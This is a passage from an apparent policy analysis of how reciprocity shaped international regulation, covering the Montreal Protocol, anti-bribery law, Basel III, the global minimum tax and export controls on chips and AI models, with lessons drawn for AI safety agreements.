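The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within one year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-members as well. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs but would lose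 its customers in every member country.

Barrett recommended this kind of sanction for treaties whose members would harm themselves by withdrawing. A government could punish an outsider by refusing imports, without putting more CFCs into the air, and its own producers welcomed the restriction.

The members later used the trade ban to press each other to ratify additions to the treaty. When they added chemicals in London in 1990, each country had to ratify the change separately. According to a note from the Global Atmosphere Division (1993), members that had neither ratified it nor supplied the required data by a deadline in 1993 would count as non-members for the new chemicals, and the other members would stop trading those chemicals with them.

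### Tightening without fresh ratification

For chemicals that the treaty already covers, members can change the size and timing of the cuts by a simpler method called adjustment. It works as follows:

1. Expert panels assess the latest science, technology and costs.
2. The members meet and try to agree on a change by consensus.
3. If they cannot agree, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. In the 1987 text, the majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. The London Amendment, published by UNEP, replaced that condition with separate majorities of the developing countries and of the others.
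4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. The clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* normally brings it into force six months after official notice.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect without another vote in national parliaments. The members adopted the London adjustments on June 29, 1990, and the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that they took effect on March 7, 1991, a little over eight months later. An affected industry that had failed to stop ratification in 1988 therefore could not try again to block the treaty in the Senate when its terms became stricter. It still lobbied the government's delegation. Whether AI rules could use a similar procedure depends on how much authority legislatures would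 give up in advance.

### From a 50 percent cut to a phase-out

In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in early March its chairman refused. On March 15 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont promised to end production as substitutes became available. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* dates this reversal to three weeks after the refusal.

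DuPont officials attributed the company's decision to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals to the science. They also knew that Congress was considering bills that went further than the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. Maxwell and Briscoe add that a DuPont vice-president warned his colleagues that a rival might announce first and get the public credit.

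Falkner gives much of the credit for the treaty's later tightening to companies that used CFCs. Electronics makers had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, but within a few years they found other ways to clean circuit boards or changed their processes so the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol companies switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's proposed replacement. Each success made a complete phase-out look more affordable to governments.

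The German producer Hoechst behaved most like the exporters in the strengthening argument. CFCs brought in only 0.5 percent of its revenue, and in 1989 it set a 1995 date for ending production. Hoechst and Solvay, the other German producer, then urged their government to seek the same reductions across Europe so that their competitors would face them too. Germany proposed a 1995 deadline to the European Community, which settled on 2000. One day later, President George H. W. Bush announced the same date for the United States, if safe substitutes were available.

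| Agreement | What it required of industrialized countries | What American companies had sought |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFC use by 1998 | A limit on growth |
| London, 1990 | End CFC production by 2000 | A phase-out, but not as early as 1996 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFC production by 1996 and phase out HCFCs by 2030 | A long life for HCFCs |

HCFCs are CFC substitutes that do less damage to ozone. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with them and told Congress that early limits on them would discourage investment. Miro and Cox, writing for an American association of heating and cooling engineers, called the 2030 date a major victory for their industry. The British producer ICI had moved faster into HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and Falkner found that European governments then pushed for earlier HCFC limits while the United States resisted. The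 two sides had held roughly opposite positions in the mid-1980s.

Dow Chemical fought to keep its solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane out of the treaty, according to a teaching case published by the EPA (2017). DuPont's position on CFCs changed with its progress on substitutes. In January 1990 it testified that a 1996 phase-out would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project). In 1991 it encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable.

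### Substitutes explain more than reciprocity does

All these companies sold abroad or competed with companies that did. American producers began losing sales to unregulated rivals in 1978, but they supported a treaty only after new domestic rules seemed likely and a profitable replacement seemed possible. Afterward, they took positions that favored the products they had to sell. If the lost sales had driven their lobbying, they would have supported a treaty from 1978.

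The substitutes alone were not enough, however. DuPont knew of several by 1980 but stopped work on them because nobody would pay for them. The threat of American regulation made CFCs a poor long-term business, and the prospect of a treaty then made the substitutes worth developing.

In the earlier example of a developer choosing between repeal and extension, the developer would value extension more than repeal if the rule also created a new product worth more than 3 a year to it. The developer would then also oppose a joint repeal, because it would lose the market for that product. This may explain why chemical companies did not turn against the CFC rules once all their competitors faced them, although the erosion argument predicts that they would. In 2002 the Alliance was still calling on all countries to comply, according to ACHR News' *Alliance Urges Continued Support for Montreal Protocol*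 (2002).

Reciprocity mattered more for the Montreal Protocol's reach. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or about $3.6 trillion if the rest of the world joined. Sunstein concludes that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it gained either way. But its share of emissions was shrinking. Ozone loss by 2100 was projected to be 50 percent without controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent with the treaty. Some other governments were probably willing to make large cuts only if their competitors did too, and developing countries wanted financial help, which the members provided through a fund.

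The first premise of the strengthening argument held, because the American rule cost exporters sales. The second and third held only after 1986, and mostly because of rules the companies expected rather than the one they already had. The fourth held for European countries once their producers saw a market in substitutes, but developing countries joined for money and access to trade. The fifth held for CFCs but not for HCFCs, which the same companies defended.

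An AI developer would be in DuPont's position if a safety rule created demand for something it could sell and its rivals could not easily copy. Testing tools and secure computing might qualify, though for most developers they would probably bring in far less than the models. A strict rule could also raise the price of approved models by driving weaker competitors out. The remaining developers would then have a reason to defend the rule, but also to prefer whichever requirements were hardest for newcomers to meet.

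### Hidden CFC production and the move to HFCs

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for almost all uses. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half since 2012. The most likely explanation was undeclared new production. In 2019 a second team traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and global emissions soon fell back to roughly their earlier level.

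The Montreal Protocol survived a breach that went unreported for about six years, and no member responded by making CFCs again. This fits Sunstein's view that most countries had no wish to defect. Scientists could detect the breach by measuring the gas from thousands of miles away, without the producing country's permission. A secretly skipped AI safety test would be harder to detect because it releases nothing that a foreign laboratory can sample.

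In October 2016 the members extended the treaty to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. HFCs warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. Most industrialized countries agreed to cut them by 85 percent by 2036. The amendment also includes its own ban on trade with non-members, starting in 2033.

The American industry group, by then renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, announced its support for negotiating an HFC amendment in February 2014, according to ACHR News' *Alliance Supports Covering HFCs under Montreal Protocol* (2014). That September it adopted a goal of cutting global HFC emissions by 80 percent by 2050. The Climate Initiatives Platform's *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy* describes the group's long-standing aim as setting policy internationally to avoid a patchwork of rules at lower levels of government. As with CFCs, some members also had newer refrigerants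 to sell, so we cannot tell from this case how much each motive mattered.

Congress wrote the 85 percent reduction into American law in 2020, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. In September 2025 the EPA, citing cost, proposed looser limits and later deadlines for some cooling equipment that uses HFCs, but its proposal left the overall reduction in the statute unchanged. So even in the strongest of these cases, a government could relax parts of its domestic rules without leaving the treaty.

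### Bribery: loosening the rule while extending it

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments abroad. The act makes it a crime for American companies, and foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, to bribe foreign officials for business. No other major exporting country had a comparable law at the time. Germany let its companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until the late 1990s.

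American exporters complained that they were losing contracts, and many first tried to weaken the law. A bill to relax it passed the Senate in 1981 but died in the House. The trade act of 1988 gave exporters part of what they wanted by narrowing companies' liability for bribes paid through agents and exempting small payments to speed up routine official acts. It also directed the president to seek an agreement that would bind the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies.

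Full repeal was never realistic, since few legislators would vote openly to legalize bribery. The exporters therefore tried to weaken the law and extend it to other countries at the same time. An AI developer could likewise ask its government to drop the most expensive part of an audit rule and then seek other countries' agreement to the rest.

Researchers disagree about how many sales American companies lost because of the 1977 US law against foreign bribery. In a 1984 study, John Graham found no harm to American exporters' competitive performance. James Hines, in *Forbidden Payment* (1995), found that American business activity fell sharply after 1977 in countries where officials commonly took bribes. In the mid-1990s the US government claimed that foreign bribery had undercut American bids on contracts worth about $45 billion in roughly a year, but outsiders could not check the intelligence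 behind that figure. Companies could lobby on the belief that they were losing sales, whether or not the losses were large.

The OECD countries and several others signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, which requires each member to make bribing foreign officials a crime. European exporters got little that they wanted from it, so the fourth premise of the strengthening argument mostly did not hold in this case. American pressure and a series of corruption scandals in Europe probably did more to persuade European governments.

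Members of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention review one another's laws and enforcement and publish the results, but the convention has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade ban. The reviews have sometimes worked. After Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia in 2006, reviewers criticized it repeatedly, and in 2010 Parliament passed a bribery law that is stricter than the American one in some respects. For example, it doesn't exempt small payments to speed up routine work.

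But most members have done little to enforce the agreement. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, rated 47 exporting countries in 2022 and found active enforcement in only two, the United States and Switzerland. Much of the risk to foreign companies came from American prosecutors. Siemens, for example, paid $800 million to settle with US authorities in 2008. The newly bound exporters did not lobby for enforcement against everyone else, which the fifth premise would require them to do. Unlike DuPont, they had no new product that the rule would help them sell.

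### The American retreat of 2025

On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases under the 1977 act for 180 days, except where the attorney general allowed them. In the order, he argued that excessive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage and harmed national security. Exporters had complained of the same disadvantage in the 1980s, and the treaty meant to address it had been signed nearly three decades before the order. The complaint still had some basis because so few other countries were enforcing their bribery laws.

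The department ended the pause on June 9 with new guidelines that direct prosecutors to give weight to links with drug cartels, national security, and whether a bribe deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. The guidelines also discourage prosecutors from pursuing routine business practices. Article 5 of the convention bars considerations of national economic interest from influencing investigations or prosecutions. The guidelines are hard to reconcile with that article, but the convention doesn't allow members to penalize one another for breaching it.

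In March 2025, while the pause was in force, Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint task force of anti-corruption prosecutors, and none of the three announced a pause of its own. The erosion argument would predict that other countries loosened their enforcement in response to the pause. It is too early to tell whether the three countries will keep up their enforcement, because foreign bribery cases take years to build, and a government can quietly reduce enforcement by opening fewer of them.

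American companies also gained less from the change than they would have from repeal. Those with business in Britain can face prosecution there. The usual American time limit for bribery charges is five years, so prosecutors under the next president could still bring charges in 2029 over a bribe paid in 2025.

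## Bank capital, minimum tax and export controls when one partner holds back

No other member of the anti-bribery convention is known to have followed the United States when it paused its bribery prosecutions in 2025. But Britain and the EU postponed new bank capital rules after the United States delayed its own, and countries that had adopted a global minimum tax agreed to exempt American companies from much of it.

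Neither event alone proves the erosion argument, because a government may loosen a rule for its own reasons. The order of events helps separate the causes, since the first country to loosen can't have been copying the others. The parts of the rule that a government loosened also help identify the cause. If it was foreign competition, the government should have relaxed only the parts that affect how its companies compete with foreign rivals.

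### How American banks got a common capital rule

A bank's capital is the funding it doesn't have to repay, mainly its shareholders' money. Losses reduce this capital before they reach depositors. Capital costs a bank more than borrowing does. If the difference were, say, 10 percentage points a year, a bank that had to fund 8 percent of a loan with capital instead of 4 percent would pay an extra 0.4 percent of the loan every year. A foreign competitor that needs only 4 percent could charge the borrower that much less.

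In 1982, Mexico and other Latin American countries struggled to repay American banks. Congress responded with the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. American banks complained that their Japanese competitors operated with much less capital.

In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common bank capital standard, and banks from other countries faced the prospect of having to meet it to do business in New York and London. Japan and the other main banking countries soon agreed to a wider deal through the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards. Their 1988 accord, later known as Basel I, required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets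 by the end of 1992. It also let banks count 45 percent of their unrealized gains on shares toward part of the requirement, a concession that suited Japanese banks with large shareholdings.

Political scientists disagree about why the other countries accepted the accord. In 1989, Ethan Kapstein credited regulators' shared concern about fragile banks, backed by the market power of the United States and Britain. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that Congress wanted to give voters safer banks without costing American banks business, and that the accord did this by shifting costs to foreign banks, above all Japanese ones. On their account, Japan accepted a deal that left it worse off than no deal because exclusion from American and British markets would have been even worse.

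Either way, the early steps of the strengthening argument hold better here than for CFCs. A domestic rule imposed a cost, the banks wanted their rivals to bear it too, and their government obtained a common rule within five years. Repealing the domestic rule instead was unlikely so soon after a debt crisis.

### The American retreat from Basel III

Basel standards have no legal force until each country adopts them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee wrote a stricter set, Basel III, and completed most of it in 2017. Two of the last parts, the output floor and the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), caused the most trouble. The output floor applies to banks that estimate risks with their own models and stops the result from falling below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula would give. The FRTB changes how much capital banks need for the securities and derivatives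 they trade.

American regulators proposed their version in July 2023. Banking Dive reports that it would have raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19 percent, and that Republicans defeated both this plan and a 9 percent version in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* puts the 2023 proposal's increase at 9 percent across all banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The two figures cover different groups of banks, but that may not explain the whole gap.

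On March 19, 2026, regulators appointed by the Trump administration issued a new bank capital proposal. The law firm Debevoise (2026) attributes the rewrite to the backlash against the first proposal. Estimates of the new proposal's effect depend on whether they include other rules the regulators were changing at the same time. American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* gives the Federal Reserve's figures for the whole package, which also include capital cuts of 5.2 percent for other banks above $100 billion and 7.8 percent for smaller ones.

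| American proposal | Change in capital required of the biggest banks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +19% | Banking Dive |
| 2024 | +9% | Banking Dive |
| March 2026, Basel III rule alone | +1.6% | Congressional Research Service |
| March 2026, as a package | −4.8% | American Banker |
| March 2026, with three other recent rules | −6% | Congressional Research Service |

Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* gives a lower estimate, a cut of 2.4 percent for the biggest banks. The memorandum also describes the surcharges in the 2023 plan as "gold-plated" and supports closer alignment with international standards. A standard that the Basel Committee wrote as a minimum thus became an argument against stricter rules. But the new plan also falls short of that standard in places. Business Recorder reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged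 "modest deviations from the 2017 Basel agreement".

Domestic politics explains most of this retreat. Banks and their allies in Congress fought the 2023 plan, and then an election changed who ran the agencies. The pressure group Better Markets has sued over the new plan and alleges that Bowman secretly met the heads of large banks to shape the rules (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The Federal Reserve asked the court in November to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending. On December 1 Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The existing American requirements apply until new rules take effect.

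### How the delay reached London and Brussels

European lawmakers had prepared for a partner that held back. Article 461a of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires the European Commission to monitor how other countries apply the trading rules. If they deviate significantly, the Commission can postpone the EU's version by up to two years and soften it for up to three years. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), lawmakers singled out trading because banks in wholesale markets can easily sell across borders.

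| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A second plan to raise capital fails | Postpones the trading rules from 2025 to 2026 | Postpones the whole package by six months, to January 2026 |
| 2025 | Issues no new Basel III proposal | Postpones the trading rules to 2027 | Postpones the package to January 2027 |
| 2026 | Proposes to lower capital requirements overall | Keeps the 2027 date but offsets increases for three years | Confirms 2027, but delays the part on banks' own trading models to 2028 |

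British and EU officials cited the American delay as a reason for postponing their own rules. The Bank of England said it wanted "greater clarity" about American plans and had also considered competitiveness and growth. When the EU postponed its rules a second time, its financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, called hesitation elsewhere "worrying", EUbusiness reported. Earlier in the month that the Bank announced its delay, its deputy governor Sam Woods had warned against joining a "race to the bottom", according to Zawya.

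By June 2026 the Commission had used up its power to postpone the rules, so it softened them instead. Its main measure is a multiplier that cancels any increase in a bank's capital requirement for trading. Suppose a bank must hold €100 million of capital under the old method and €125 million under the new one. A multiplier of 0.8 brings the requirement back to €100 million. The multiplier is optional and available only to banks whose requirement would rise, and banks recalculate it every three months.

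The June measure also weakens a test of whether a bank's own trading model works. Under the Basel standard, a trading desk that fails the test has to use the standard formula. For three years, European banks would have to run the test, but failing it would not affect their capital requirements. The Commission says that desks can fail even when their models are sound, and that other jurisdictions have also made the test non-binding.

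From January 2027 to the end of 2029, the new standard would be in force in the EU without raising capital requirements for any bank that used the multiplier.

The relief may also outlast 2029. In May, Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported that the Commission would begin work on new rules later in the year to keep pace with the United States. That same month, Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, noted that the American rejection of the output floor had raised a similar problem. The details were still unsettled in December, when Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, expected the Commission to drop one form of relief while dealers asked for another that would reward diversified trading.

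### How much of the European loosening came from abroad

The EU's choice of which rules to relax suggests that it was responding to foreign competition. It delayed the trading rules but has applied every other part of Basel III since January 1, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, even though the United States had not adopted the package. If European politicians had simply wanted lighter capital rules, they could have delayed the rest too. If the United States had applied the trading rules on time, the Commission would have had a much weaker case for using Article 461a and might have had to ask legislators for a new law.

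European banks also wanted the relief for its own sake. Their trade association, AFME, welcomed the multiplier and argued that international alignment avoids fragmentation. American and European banks were each pressing their regulators for lower requirements, much as the erosion argument predicts. The American delay gave European banks an argument for relief and the Commission a legal power to grant it.

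Britain is a less clear case. It delayed the whole package, including rules on mortgages and business loans, where many of its banks compete mainly at home. The Labour government was pressing regulators to promote growth. White and Tabahriti reported that the same pressure was behind a later announcement, which delayed the rules on trading models and eased requirements for mid-sized banks. Domestic politics might well have caused some delay even if the Americans had acted on time.

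But Britain temporarily delayed its rules and changed little else. Its final rules of January 2026 made no substantive changes to the near-final version outside trading, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The Bank of England also shortened the transition period so that the rules would still apply in full from January 2030. The EU, by contrast, kept its date for trading but gave up most of the rule's effect.

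In the repeated game described earlier, a country withdraws its cooperation to punish the other side for cheating. The European delays did little to punish American regulators for their own delays. American banks' EU subsidiaries follow EU capital rules, so looser European rules may even have saved those banks money. Because the two sets of rules were linked, the loosening spread, but this gave the United States no reason to reverse it.

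### A minimum tax that outsiders could not easily escape

The global minimum tax was much better protected against a country that stayed out. In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they operate. The agreement had to settle who would collect the difference when a country charged less.

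Suppose a group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Leaving aside some deductions, the group owes another 10, and the rules name three possible collectors:

1. The low-tax country can collect the 10 itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

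A government that refused to take part would therefore save its multinationals little, because other governments would collect the tax instead. A country that applies the undertaxed profits rule gains revenue, which makes this threat more credible than those in Barrett's model, where punishing a cheat often hurts the punisher.

The United States helped write the global minimum tax rules in 2020 and 2021, as Accounting Times recounts, but Congress never adopted them. American law already had its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which works differently. Under the undertaxed profits rule, other countries could tax an American group simply because the United States had not adopted the global version, according to Grant Thornton's account of the later exemption. In January 2025 the Trump administration called the rules discriminatory.

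That May, the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that included Section 899. It would have raised American taxes by 5 percentage points a year, up to a maximum of 20, on companies and investors from countries with an undertaxed profits rule or certain other taxes. In June the G7 governments agreed in principle to exempt American groups, and Republicans then removed Section 899 from the bill.

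The wider group of countries took six more months to write the exemption. Its 147 members agreed to the text on January 5, 2026, according to RSM. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the exemption covers the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that existing American law taxes profits robustly enough. It applies to financial years beginning in 2026 or later. Countries still have to enact it through their own laws, though Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) reports that the EU has confirmed it applies there.

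### Why governments exempted American groups

Domestic politics in the other countries can't easily explain this exemption. Their governments gave up potential revenue and left their own multinationals subject to rules that American competitors no longer faced. Those multinationals would have had reason to ask for relief for everyone, but little reason to seek it for American groups alone. The main threat to the governments was the retaliatory tax, which Republicans dropped only after the G7 agreed.

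The erosion argument predicts the right result for the minimum tax but the wrong cause. The rule was loosened because one large country threatened to make it more expensive for everyone else than an exemption would be, not because producers in every country pressed for a looser rule together. Because the threat was aimed at the tax itself, it was reciprocity in the strict sense, but it was used to remove an obligation rather than sustain one. The original American refusal, by contrast, came from domestic politics in Congress.

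Much of the minimum tax remains. EY (2026) notes that American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes, so the low-tax country in the example can still collect its 10. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expect these taxes to become the main means of enforcement in most cases. The exemption doesn't cancel obligations for 2024 or 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026). Groups headquartered elsewhere remain subject to all three rules unless their home country qualifies for the same treatment.

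The exemption does give a low-tax country more reason to drop its domestic top-up tax if it wants to attract American companies. Before 2026, if the country didn't collect the 10 from an American group, another government could, so it might as well collect the money itself. Now no other government can collect it under the global rules, although the United States may still collect something under its own. Whether any country will drop its tax is unknown. The OECD, which oversees the rules, plans to assess the effects of the new arrangement through 2029, according to Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package*.

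An AI safety agreement could copy the minimum tax by letting each member charge a fee to foreign developers whose home country doesn't require audits. The member would keep the revenue, but the United States could respond with its own fees or tariffs. The fee would probably work better against a small country than against one that hosts most of the companies the agreement aims to regulate.

### How COCOM's common list worked

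Exporters bear the cost of export controls directly, although these controls are not safety rules for developers. Governments have coordinated them since 1949, when the United States and several Western European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in the early 1950s.

Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed product to a Soviet-bloc country needed a license from its own government. For the most sensitive goods, that government had to ask the other members for an exception, which any of them could veto. The veto protected exporters as well as security, since an American machine-tool maker that lost a Soviet order could expect its government to stop a Japanese rival from taking it.

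COCOM had no treaty and no inspectors, so it depended on each member's customs officers and licensing officials. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. It got Japanese approval by describing the machines as simpler models. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. In late 1985 a former employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to COCOM, but Japanese authorities did not bring charges until 1987.

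No member responded to the breach by loosening its own controls. Japan increased penalties and hired more licensing staff, and Norway also tightened its system. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company for three years and barred Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba, from federal contracts for the same period. Some legislators had wanted to ban all Toshiba products, but American companies that relied on its parts lobbied for exceptions. Even so, Toshiba's American sales gave Japan a strong reason to repair its controls, and Japan and Norway also had a reason to do so because the Soviet Union was a shared enemy.

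### Foreign availability

Exporters' best argument against a control was foreign availability, meaning that the buyer could get the same good from a supplier outside the restriction. In that case, the exporter loses a sale and the buyer can still get the good.

The US Export Administration Act of 1979 required officials to consider whether comparable goods were available abroad in sufficient quantity to make a control ineffective. Under 1985 amendments, the president could keep a control on national security grounds despite foreign availability, but had to negotiate with the foreign supplier's government to end that availability. If the negotiations had not succeeded within six months, or 18 with an extension, the license requirement generally had to end.

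Both arguments about reciprocity apply to this procedure. An exporter facing a foreign supplier first had a reason to ask for a common control, which fits the strengthening argument. If the supplier's government refused, the exporter could use the same complaint under the law to argue for removing the control. The outcome depended on whether the supplier's country could be persuaded and on how strictly officials applied the words "comparable" and "sufficient".

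As the Soviet bloc collapsed, COCOM's members cut its industrial list sharply, and they dissolved the organization in March 1994. Exporters welcomed the new markets, but the loosening had little to do with them or with reciprocity, because the main purpose of the controls had disappeared.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and covers more countries, including Russia. It keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but no member can veto another's sale. A government that refuses a license informs the others, and one that later approves an essentially identical sale of certain goods is supposed to report it. The American machine-tool maker would now learn that a foreign rival had taken the order, but its government could not block the sale.

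National controls based on those lists remain in force. But members change the lists by consensus, so Russia can block an update aimed at its own purchases. Countries that want stricter controls on new technology have often coordinated in smaller groups instead.

### AI chips for China

The United States unilaterally restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. If allies had not followed, American toolmakers would have lost Chinese orders to Dutch and Japanese competitors. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan, the main foreign suppliers of these tools, introduced their own controls on them within about a year, in 2023.

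In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened export controls on chips by requiring licenses to sell China the H20, which the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it said it would grant the licenses. In December it announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. These decisions did not lift the controls on Nvidia's newest chips or on chipmaking tools.

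Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, used a version of the foreign availability argument. They said that if American companies could not sell to China, Huawei would, and Chinese developers would build on its technology. The test in the 1979 act would have been harder to pass, because Huawei could probably make far fewer chips than Chinese companies wanted. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The argument was stronger as a forecast of Huawei's growth, because a protected market could help it expand.

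No ally had loosened its chip controls before the United States did, but trade bargaining with China played a part in the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July reversal to a deal over rare earth magnets. As in the other disputes over chips and minerals, AI safety was not part of the exchange. Domestic factors, such as the government's share of the revenue and the chip makers' access to the president, also favored the sales, and outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

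Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. An exporter that wins looser rules at home may still lose sales if the foreign customer's government discourages the purchases. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, had predicted in 2018 that American bans on AI exports would lead other countries to adopt reciprocal bans and shut American companies out. Beijing's reaction partly fits his prediction, but it came after Washington had relaxed a restriction. American policy has not moved in only one direction, as the November 2026 limits on remote access to chips showed.

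### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI had focused on hardware. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

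Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also covered citizens of allied countries, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

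COCOM's members could generally trade listed goods with one another because they applied similar controls to outsiders. The June order made no such allowance for allies. A British or Japanese government could not have kept its citizens' access by adopting strict AI safety rules, so the order gave no government a reason to do so.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* made an argument similar to foreign availability. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. If so, the order kept little from foreign attackers, while Anthropic lost its customers. But the company was judging its own product, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The alternative it named was also American, so the government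 could have restricted that model too without foreign help.

The government began to retreat within two weeks, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to added safeguards. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

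By officials' and the company's accounts, neither the order nor its removal depended on what another country did. This was a domestic dispute with foreign effects, so it is poor evidence for either argument about reciprocity. Anthropic's promises outlasted the license requirement, but they are voluntary. The government also still claims the power to require a license, although Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers its legal basis questionable and wants Congress to replace such improvised licensing with a statute.

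A few weeks after the order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and then published its weights, as Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts. A foreign availability test would first have to establish whether Kimi K3 matched the restricted models in cyber capability. But open weights would make the procedure that Congress wrote in 1985 less effective. That procedure gave the president up to 18 months to persuade a foreign government to stop its companies from supplying a restricted good. A successful negotiation could stop the next shipment of machine tools, but nobody can recall published weights, so a negotiation over Kimi K3 could affect only the developer's later models.

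## Market access and mutual recognition of safety certificates

A government that cannot stop a foreign developer from releasing a model can still restrict what its own residents buy. It can require every seller to meet its own safety rule, as the EU does under the AI Act, or it can accept approval from a regulator in the exporter's country. Two countries that accept each other's approvals have a mutual recognition agreement.

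Whether a country accepts foreign safety certificates affects who can weaken its rules. If Japan accepted American approvals, American developers would save the cost of a second test, but any weakening of the American test would also lower the standard in Japan. A lax American regulator would not have this effect if Japan tested every model itself.

Under a less demanding arrangement, a laboratory in the exporting country tests products against the importing country's rules. The United States and the EU have done this for telecommunications equipment since 1998. Exporters avoid testing at a second laboratory, and each side keeps its own standard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), funded by Google's charitable arm, recommends an even looser arrangement in which countries' AI rules deliberately overlap. The report argues that this would ease trade and make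 it harder for companies to shop around for the laxest country.

Aviation regulators have relied on one another's approvals for decades. In frontier AI, regulators have little to recognize so far, because none of the three American state laws requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model.

### How aviation regulators check one another

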